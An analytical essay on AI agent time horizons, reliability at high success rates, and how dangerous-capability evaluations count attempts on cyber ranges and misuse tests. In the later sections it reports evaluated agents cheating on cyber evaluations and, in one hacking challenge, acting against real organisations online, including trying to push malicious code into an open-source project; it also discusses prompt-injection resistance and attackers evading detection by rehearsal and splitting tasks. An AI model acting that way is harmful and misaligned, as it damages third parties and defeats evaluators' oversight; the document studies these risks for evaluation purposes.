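METR's March note shows that the shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail those. These failures flatten the curve, which can then cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

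Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting used a single slope $\beta$ for all models. The same note describes an error in the original calculation that had kept the curves too flat. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Errors in the task lengths add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

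Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, they reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. In the simpler of their two models, the odds of success depend on task length through a flexible curve $f$ that all the AI models share:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$. METR's method corresponds to a straight line for $f$. Nguyen and Fithian found that $f$ is close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, even though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon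 of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40 minutes, which means that much of the apparent progress between them fell in the flat part.

The second model gives each task its own difficulty and allows repeated runs of a task to be correlated. An agent that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again on the next run. METR's March note tried a similar adjustment with a correlation of 0.1, which means eight runs provide as much information as about 4.7 independent ones.

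Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on unseen data better than the straight-line version. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their findings make it hard to treat equal multiples of the horizon as equal gains in ability.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect on horizons to errors in the lengths of long tasks. If someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, the task probably takes longer than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, included these attempts and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

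The same analysis treated the human times as uncertain, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long would double every horizon without changing the doubling time. But if METR's strongest engineers attempted the hardest tasks, the error would vary with task length and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

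For someone choosing an agent, these corrections matter more than the stable trend. The published 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 might become 8 hours with a different curve, or 16 after accounting for failed human attempts. None of the reanalyses changes what the agent could do during a run, so they refine the estimate only for work that allows retries.

### Longer tasks and slower feedback

METR extended its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examine public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The rest of the title states that those abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks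 and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months to appear.

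Feedback during the task may also matter. A coding agent can run its tests after every change, but an agent designing an evaluation can't easily find out whether a researcher would use it. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback. An agent without that feedback has to rely more on its own judgement, so the new tasks may come closer to measuring foresight than the old ones, even if every mistake can be undone.

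A tester could have researchers comment on a model's first draft and then let the model revise it. If the second draft were much better, the model probably had enough knowledge to do the work but failed to find the flaws in its first attempt. More feedback wouldn't be enough if the second draft were just as poor.

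## What time-horizon trends say about work that must succeed the first time

Few companies would let an agent change live records if it failed half the time. They need to know how long a task the agent can complete 95% or 99% of the time. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success, so estimating a 99% horizon requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For one recent model, three plausible assumptions give 99% horizons ranging from 50 seconds to 14 minutes.

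### From 50% to 99%

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, based on METR's chart.

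Solving METR's logistic curve for the task length $t$ at which an agent succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$t=h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is 16 hours, and $t$ is 4 hours when $p$ is 0.8, so $4=16\times 0.25^{1/\beta}$ and $\beta$ is 1. At 99%, the fraction in brackets is $1/99$, and the horizon is $16/99$ hours, or about 10 minutes.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the 80% horizon were 3 hours, the 99% horizon would be less than 4 minutes. If the 80% horizon stayed at 4 hours but the 50% horizon were 55 hours, the 99% horizon would fall to about half a minute, even though the agent would be better at long tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on long tasks flatten it and can lower the estimate for short ones. In the note, one of the main authors on METR's time horizon paper warns that, for this reason, the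 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon.

A simpler assumption is that the agent fails at a constant rate, so that its chance of success halves with every additional 16 hours of task length:

$$p=2^{-t/h},\qquad t=h\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

This curve can be calculated from the 50% figure alone. At 80%, it gives a time horizon of $16\times 0.322$ hours, or about 5 hours 9 minutes, somewhat longer than the 4 hours on METR's chart. At 99%, it gives $16\times 0.0145$ hours, or about 14 minutes.

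Nobody has measured either 99% figure. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no agent could succeed on more than 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The estimates also fall partly between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that task length makes little difference to success. A small error in the success rate could therefore move the horizon by a factor of ten.

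### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued for a constant failure rate in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. If a task is a series of steps and any of them can end the attempt, each additional stretch of work carries the same risk of failure. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life. An agent that has completed the first ten hours' worth of a task is as likely to survive the next hour's worth as it was to survive the first.

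Under this assumption, one number is enough to predict an agent's success rate at any task length. For every agent, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it. Ord chose the constant rate as a starting point because it is the simplest model and fits METR's data reasonably well.

He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allows the failure rate to change with task length. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which in terms of the 50% horizon is

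$$p=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The failure rate is constant when $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but Ord was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model and around 0.6 for most. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Logistic, β = 1 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
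|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 4 h | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 1 h 47 min | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
| 95% | 51 min | 1 h 11 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 14 min | 50 s |

Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

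A falling failure rate may not mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The curves compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when a run went wrong. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the rest. Its average success rate would drop quickly at first and then more slowly, because most of its successes on long tasks would be of the kind it is good at. This would look like a falling failure rate, even though the rate for each kind of task stayed constant.

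The human results suggest something similar. Ord gives a value of about 0.37 for people, which implies that a person with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a second. It seems more likely that the curve mixes very different kinds of people and tasks, and that extrapolating it to 99% reliability gives meaningless results.

### What repairs do to the curve

In the constant-rate argument, any step can end the attempt, which isn't true of an agent that can repair its errors. If the agent repairs each error with the same probability, as in the earlier error-and-repair model, the failure rate is lower but still constant. The shape of the curve changes when the chance of repair depends on the task or on how much of the work the agent can redo.

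Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate, but checks its finished work and can start over once if it is wrong. If the check is perfect and the two tries are independent, the agent succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^2$, where $s$ is the probability that a single try succeeds.

| | With a second try | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 16 h | 9 h |
| 99% horizon | 82 min | 8 min |

Taking away an agent's second try shortens its 50% time horizon by less than half but its 99% horizon by about 90%. With two tries, the agent needs only a 90% chance of success on each to be 99% reliable. A 99% horizon measured with retries can therefore be a much worse guide to work that allows only one try than a 50% horizon measured the same way.

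This agent's curve also bends in the opposite direction from the curve in Hamilton's results, since the agent almost never fails on short tasks. His finding thus doesn't show that agents have stopped repairing their errors, or that they repair many, because different mixtures of errors, repairs and task difficulty can produce the same curve.

### How success changed across 396 tasks

METR's tasks come mostly from software. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) tested whether reliability also falls with task length in other kinds of work. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, split evenly across four ranges of estimated human completion time. Ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. These are the average single-attempt success rates in the simpler harness.

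| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would at a constant failure rate. They treat tasks in the second length band as twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third as four times as long. At a constant failure rate, they expect an agent that succeeds in the first band with probability $p$ to succeed with probability $p^2$ in the second and $p^4$ in the third. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of tasks in the first band, which implies about 33% in the third, but it scored 22.2%.

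Their own table doesn't support this as a general finding. Six of the ten models fell below the prediction in the second band, one of them by a fraction of a point, but only two did in the third. A ratio of four is also too low in human time, because every task in the third band takes at least six times as long as any task in the first. If the prediction is $p^6$ instead, no model falls below it. The results fit Ord's revised view better than a constant rate, and much better than a rising one.

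The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. On a measure that gives partial credit for completed parts of a task, the average programming score fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest, while the document-processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length requires 15 to 25. If agents make errors at a roughly constant rate per action, they will make more errors per hour of human work on programming tasks than on document tasks.

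A good score on short tasks also did not guarantee a good score on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate in the shortest band, at 94.9%, but dropped to 66.7% in the longest. MiniMax M2.5 scored one point lower in the shortest band and 82.8% in the longest. The share of GLM's attempts that ended before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% to 25%. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that agents persist in early errors, though the first part of a long task may simply be harder.

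These models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, so their success rates don't indicate how well Mythos Preview or its successors would do. The agents also worked on copies of files and could run commands and fix their work within an attempt. The drop in success on longer tasks is therefore a drop in reliability when agents can retry.

### Do the 50% and 99% horizons grow together?

If successive models have curves of the same shape, the horizon at each success rate is a fixed multiple of the 50% horizon, and all horizons double at the same pace. Ord reports that the shape parameter $k$ changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from a lower failure rate at every task length, which is evidence that horizons at higher reliability have been growing at the same pace as the 50% horizon.

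This evidence is weaker for 99% than for 80%, because a small change in the curve's shape makes a large difference at 99%. Suppose a new model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, twice its predecessor's, but $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.85. Its 99% horizon would then be 4.3 minutes, compared with 4.8 for its predecessor. METR's results are too noisy to rule out a change of that size between two individual models. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low $k$, because it did much better at 50% than at 80% compared with other models. Its estimated $k$ was close to theirs, which he found puzzling and thought might be due to noise.

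Some fitting methods also assume that horizons at every reliability level grow in parallel. The version of METR's analysis that uses one $\beta$ for all models predicts new results well, but it makes this assumption, so it cannot show whether horizons at some reliability levels grow faster than at others.

### Do forgiving tasks predict unforgiving ones?

Even perfectly parallel growth wouldn't show that agents are getting better at work they can't redo. For example, a new version of the earlier agent could repair 90% of its errors instead of 80% but still make an error on 5% of its steps.

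| | Repairs 80% of errors | Repairs 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| 99% horizon | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 50% horizon where nothing can be repaired | about 14 steps | about 14 steps |

Both horizons on the forgiving task double, so a chart of them would show parallel lines. The horizon on the unforgiving task doesn't change. If the new version had instead made half as many errors, the horizons on both tasks would have doubled.

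Models have probably improved at both planning and recovering from mistakes. The planning results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that foresight can improve a great deal when the rules are known. But the small models that Zhu and colleagues trained got better at recovering while their ordinary steps got slightly worse. To find out how much of a time-horizon trend carries over to work that must succeed the first time, a tester would have to run several generations of models on the same tasks, with and without repairs, and compare the two growth rates. Testing a single recent model under both conditions would show the current gap, but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

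### OpenAI's own research tasks

Data from real work can be less artificial than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI measured its own agents on its own tasks, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the estimated times. A larger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may account for part of the rise.

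The effect could be large because success varies by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running trained models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If 70% of the tasks were monitoring, the rate would be 63%, even if the agents had not improved. The bias could also lower the overall rate, since researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work.

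The amount of help the agents got also matters. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that succeeds after a researcher corrects it halfway through has had a retry with expert feedback. The November rates are more informative because they are for work without that help. But the agent could still run its code, read the errors and try again, so 35% isn't a first-time success rate. Some apparent successes may also be wrong, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

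The figures also allow a rough test of parallel growth. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the October curve is much flatter. This is weak evidence against parallel growth, because the 80% figures lie far below the two-hour minimum of the data, and rounding in the published percentages could move them by several minutes. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could also flatten the curve. But the comparison shows that the 50% horizon can grow rapidly without the same growth at 80%, even on tasks that allow repairs.

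### Marcus and Naam

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, responded to the Mythos Preview result within days in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low and arbitrary bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He grants that the model has nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% but points out that plenty of room remains at 80%.

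METR's researchers have conceded most of this. The note quoted above says that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and that existing benchmarks can't measure a 99% horizon. The best defence of the 50% horizon is that it is the easiest to estimate, and that it tracks progress at other success rates as long as the curve keeps its shape. A 50% success rate is also useful to someone who can easily check the work and discard the failures. These points support using the 50% horizon to follow the trend, but not to decide what an agent can be trusted with.

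Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models. The source of the progress matters for one-shot work, because an interpreter's error messages help only if the agent can still change the code. It makes little difference to someone who only cares whether a program works.

Naam objects that time horizons on benchmarks greatly exceed those in real work. From data published by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Horizons projected from general benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October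 than such projections predict.

Part of the gap comes from measuring tasks by the time different people take. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers on the same fixes. Researchers at OpenAI and Google presumably estimate times for people who know the code. Adjusting for this would leave a gap of about twofold if the ratio at those companies were 18, and seven- or eightfold if it were 5. Naam acknowledges that this could account for up to a tenfold difference but argues that it isn't enough to explain the gap. His comparison also uses projected horizons rather than measured ones, so some of the gap may come from error in the projection.

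His point about slow growth is weaker at 50% reliability. OpenAI's data give a rough doubling time of five months there, which is between METR's estimates of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Growth seems to have slowed mainly at higher reliability levels, the ones that matter for work that has to succeed the first time.

Another reply comes from METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But the estimate covers well-defined tasks, and METR cautions that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The finding is a good reason to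 doubt that progress has stalled in general, but it doesn't address Naam's main argument that progress on well-defined tasks carries over poorly to messier work.

### Reading a 16-hour horizon

Suppose a company is considering Mythos Preview for two jobs, each of which would take an outside contractor about 16 hours. One is to speed up a program with thorough tests. The other is to merge duplicate customer accounts in a live database with no backup.

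The published horizon is directly useful for the program. If the job resembles METR's tasks, the company can expect the agent to succeed about half the time. Checking the result might take an hour, and after a failure the contractor would do the whole job. The expected human time is $1+0.5\times16$, or 9 hours, instead of 16. A maintainer who knows the code might do the same job in about 53 minutes to 3 hours 12 minutes. Delegating it would save her 36 minutes at the upper end of that range and add about half an hour at the lower end.

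These calculations treat 16 hours as exact, but it is a rough estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The company should therefore try the agent on a few similar programs first. This carries no risk because the company can restore anything a failed attempt changes.

For the database, the 50% figure may be badly wrong. A merged account can't be separated again if nobody kept the original records. In the error-and-repair model, suppose that the agent succeeds half the time on a long forgiving task and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. Its chance of making no errors at all, and so of succeeding where repairs are impossible, is approximately

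$$0.5^{1/(1-r)}.$$

| Share of errors repaired in the test | Chance of success without repairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

METR's horizon is compatible with every row because it doesn't include $r$. The lower rows may be too pessimistic, because the agent's errors could be concentrated in a few tasks, and it might take more care if it knew a merge was final. The company also can't make the job safe by splitting it into ten-minute pieces. The 10-minute estimate for 99% reliability comes from the same forgiving tasks, and even if each piece had an independent 99% chance of success, a hundred of them would all succeed only 37% of the time.

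The company could learn more by copying the database and having the agent do the merge on the copy. If it can keep a copy as a backup, mistakes can be undone and the published horizon becomes relevant again. If it can't, perhaps for legal reasons, it can still count the wrong merges the agent makes on the test copy before the agent corrects any of them.

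## Choosing the number of attempts when testing for dangerous capabilities

A company that lets an agent merge customer records needs to know how often it merges them correctly on the first attempt. A developer deciding whether to release a model that can break into computer networks has to consider that an attacker may need it to work only once and can discard the failures. A success rate too low for merging records could therefore still be alarming for network attacks.

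### Matching the measure to the decision

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at some task. The table shows how three people would read that result.

| Question | Measure | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model ever do this harmful task? | pass@k, with k as large as an attacker could afford | 97% for ten attempts |
| Can I rely on every run? | pass^k | 0.0006% for ten runs |
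| Will it work if the first failure ends the matter? | One-shot competence | 30%, or less if the runs included repairs |

The developer wants a generous upper bound on what the model can do, because underestimating it can lead to a release without necessary safeguards, which is worse than adding unnecessary ones. Testers therefore allow many attempts and large budgets, and often switch off protections that would block the model in normal use.

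OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker makes $n$ attempts to talk the model into giving harmful help, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. The model's pass^n is therefore one minus the attacker's pass@n.

A high average can therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in a related test, where other people's text contains instructions meant to mislead the agent. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, then at the 99.79% rate, the chance of at least one success would be 19% over 100 attacks and 88% over 1,000. Real attacks aren't independent, since a model that withstands one will probably withstand a near copy, so these figures may overstate the risk.

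### How developers and testers count attempts

System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, often use several counting rules in one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists five in-house cyber tests and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, gives the number of trials for one of the five, Firefox 147. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's rules, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers outside tests by a security company.

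| Test | Source | Attempts and limits | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 5 per task | Achievements from all five, combined |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 4 per task, with tokens added up for pass@4 | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | A token limit but no time limit | Full success only, shown by tokens used |
| Resistance to misuse | OpenAI | n attacks | Safe behaviour in all n |
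| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | No number in OpenAI's summary | Solved at least once, and average success rate |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic, as reported by onyxdigital | 250 trials | Share of trials that succeed |
| Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 5 per task, 2.5 million tokens each | Average success rate |
| Network range | AISI | 10 runs, 100 million tokens each | Average steps completed, and number of complete runs |

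The ExploitBench scoring rule is even more generous than pass@5. Each task has 16 milestones, and reaching the most serious one in any attempt earns full marks. Otherwise, the score is the number of different milestones reached across all five attempts. If one attempt reaches milestones 1 to 6 and another reaches 1 to 4 and 7, the model gets 7 out of 16, although neither attempt reached more than six. The score is a reasonable upper bound for someone who can combine partial results, but a poor measure of a single run. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which OpenAI thinks may be inflated because the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training.

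The choice of rule makes a large difference on CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six at least once and averaged 27%. The "at least once" figures are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The averages can be interpreted without it, but they aren't first-time success rates, because Irregular designed the test to include recovery from intermediate failures.

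On Firefox 147, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 trials (8.8%) and Claude Opus 5 in 131 (52%). A rule requiring only one success would have given both models the same score. With 250 trials, the average is precise enough to show the difference. Anthropic has also reported plain pass@1 on the older Cybench challenges, from 10 or 30 trials per challenge.

AISI keeps a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without it the model also solved the sixth every time. A developer who wants an upper bound on capability therefore has to raise the token limit as well as the number of attempts, because repeating a run that is too short may never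 produce a success.

### What "can complete it" means on a 32-step range

AISI's network range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs in April 2026. Results for later models followed in May and July. The July results come from AISI's joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

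| Model | Reported | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models in the July comparison | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

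In April, "Mythos Preview can complete the range" meant that at least one of ten runs had reached the last step. The chance of a single run reaching it was about 30%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%. For the newer version, the chance was about 60%, with an interval from 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least as large as three completions against six, in ten runs each, would occur about 37% of the time. Results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", make the improvement more convincing. The newer version completed that range in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

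Neither rate measures how often the model would succeed if its first mistake ended the attack. Within a run, it could try something, fail and try again until it had used 100 million tokens. AISI notes that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. A defended version in which the first alert ended the run would give a better estimate of one-shot competence, and the success rate would probably be lower. We can't estimate how much lower from the published totals, because they don't include the number of alerts per run.

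UK AISI and CAISI conclude from one complete run in ten that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, given access to the network. This correctly answers the developer's question, since a single genuine success proves that the model can do it. But the conclusion then depends on that one success being genuine. AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester should read the transcript of a lone success before relying on it.

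Incomplete runs also matter. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs in April completed all 32 steps, and the average across all ten was 22, so the other seven averaged about 18. An intruder who gets that far may already have done damage, or a person could take over where the agent got stuck. A rule that counts only complete runs can therefore understate the risk, even if it allows the agent a generous ten attempts.

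### Does reliance on retries limit the danger?

If an agent succeeds mainly by retrying, anything that penalizes failure should make it less dangerous. For example, an agent that needs twenty attempts is less of a threat when someone is monitoring for failed attempts, because they may stop it before it succeeds.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed try leads to the attacker being shut out for good with probability $d$. An attacker who fails without being shut out is back where it started, so its overall chance of success $S$ satisfies

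$$S=p+(1-p)(1-d)S,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

| Success per try | No failure brings a response | 10% of failures do | 50% of failures do | Every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

If defenders never respond, all four attackers eventually succeed. If defenders catch half of the failures, the strongest attacker still succeeds three times in four, while the weakest almost never does. Detection therefore works best against agents that depend on retries, and it will become less useful as agents get better at succeeding on the first attempt.

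OpenAI relies on a version of this argument for biological and chemical risks. It is less concerned about a single harmful answer getting past one of its defences because it expects a malicious user to need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting. Each further request gives the company another chance to refuse, or to block or ban the user. OpenAI presents this need for repeated help as a hypothesis. If a model's first set of instructions usually worked, the user would have less reason to come back, and the company would have fewer chances to notice the misuse.

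In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. According to the OpenAI account, the evaluation started on 25 July, while Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* gives 28 July as the date AISI detected the activity. The maintainer's refusal stopped one attempt, but the agents may have had up to three days to make others. In the calculation above, $d$ must therefore represent a response that arrives before the next try, which is a much stricter condition than eventual detection.

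### Practice runs, recoverable steps and absent defenders

If an agent has a private copy of the target, it can fail a hundred times on the copy, unseen, and then act once on the original. A defender would see only the last attempt and might conclude that the agent has excellent foresight.

OpenAI reports a laboratory test that comes close to this. Astra broke into a web browser in 29 hours, but experts later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. When asked to adapt its work to the public release, Astra succeeded in another 12 hours. This second stage also took place in a laboratory and allowed retries, so it wasn't a first-time success. But the test shows that work on an easier copy can carry over to the real product.

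Attackers can rehearse on their own copy of software that anyone can download, so an agent's need for retries may do little to protect that software. Rehearsal is less useful against a particular company's network, because an outsider doesn't know how the company has set it up or how its staff will react. To measure how much practice helps, a tester could let an agent practise without limit on one version of a range and then count only its first run on a version with different details. If the agent did nearly as well as it had in practice, the tester should stop treating its need for retries as a safeguard.

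Attackers can also divide a long task into steps that they can safely repeat. Suppose a task has 32 steps and each try at a step succeeds 80% of the time. The table shows the chance of completing the task if some steps allow up to three tries and the rest allow only one.

| Steps that allow only one try | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 77% |

The number of steps where defenders respond quickly to a failed try matters far more here than the length of the task. Defenders need several such steps, but they don't have to respond this way to every mistake. AISI's range has no such steps, so its 32-step length alone gives little reassurance.

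OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes this kind of division, in which users spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and tools. OpenAI assesses the risk across the whole campaign. A company that checks each request separately could miss such a campaign even if every failure is recorded somewhere.

The argument also fails if nobody responds. Some organisations have no one watching their network at night, or ever, and for them AISI's undefended range may be fairly realistic. onyxdigital points to Anthropic's July disclosure that its models had reached three real organisations by exploiting weak security rather than complex vulnerabilities. For targets like these, the relevant figure is the chance of success within as many attempts as the attacker can make.

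Developers have even less control over models whose trained parameters are public. Blocking and banning attackers works only while they depend on the developer's servers, and AISI notes that people can run copies of these models on private systems where no one can monitor them. In that case, only the target can impose consequences for failed attempts.

Reliance on retries limits the danger an agent poses, but only for some targets. The case for this is strongest where an outsider can't build a good copy of the target, several steps can't be retried without detection, and defenders respond within minutes. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. Running the same agents on otherwise identical ranges with and without defenders would show how much of the current success rate remains when defenders respond.

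### When retries are cheap

A low pass@1 can be falsely reassuring when another attempt costs little. AISI estimates that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

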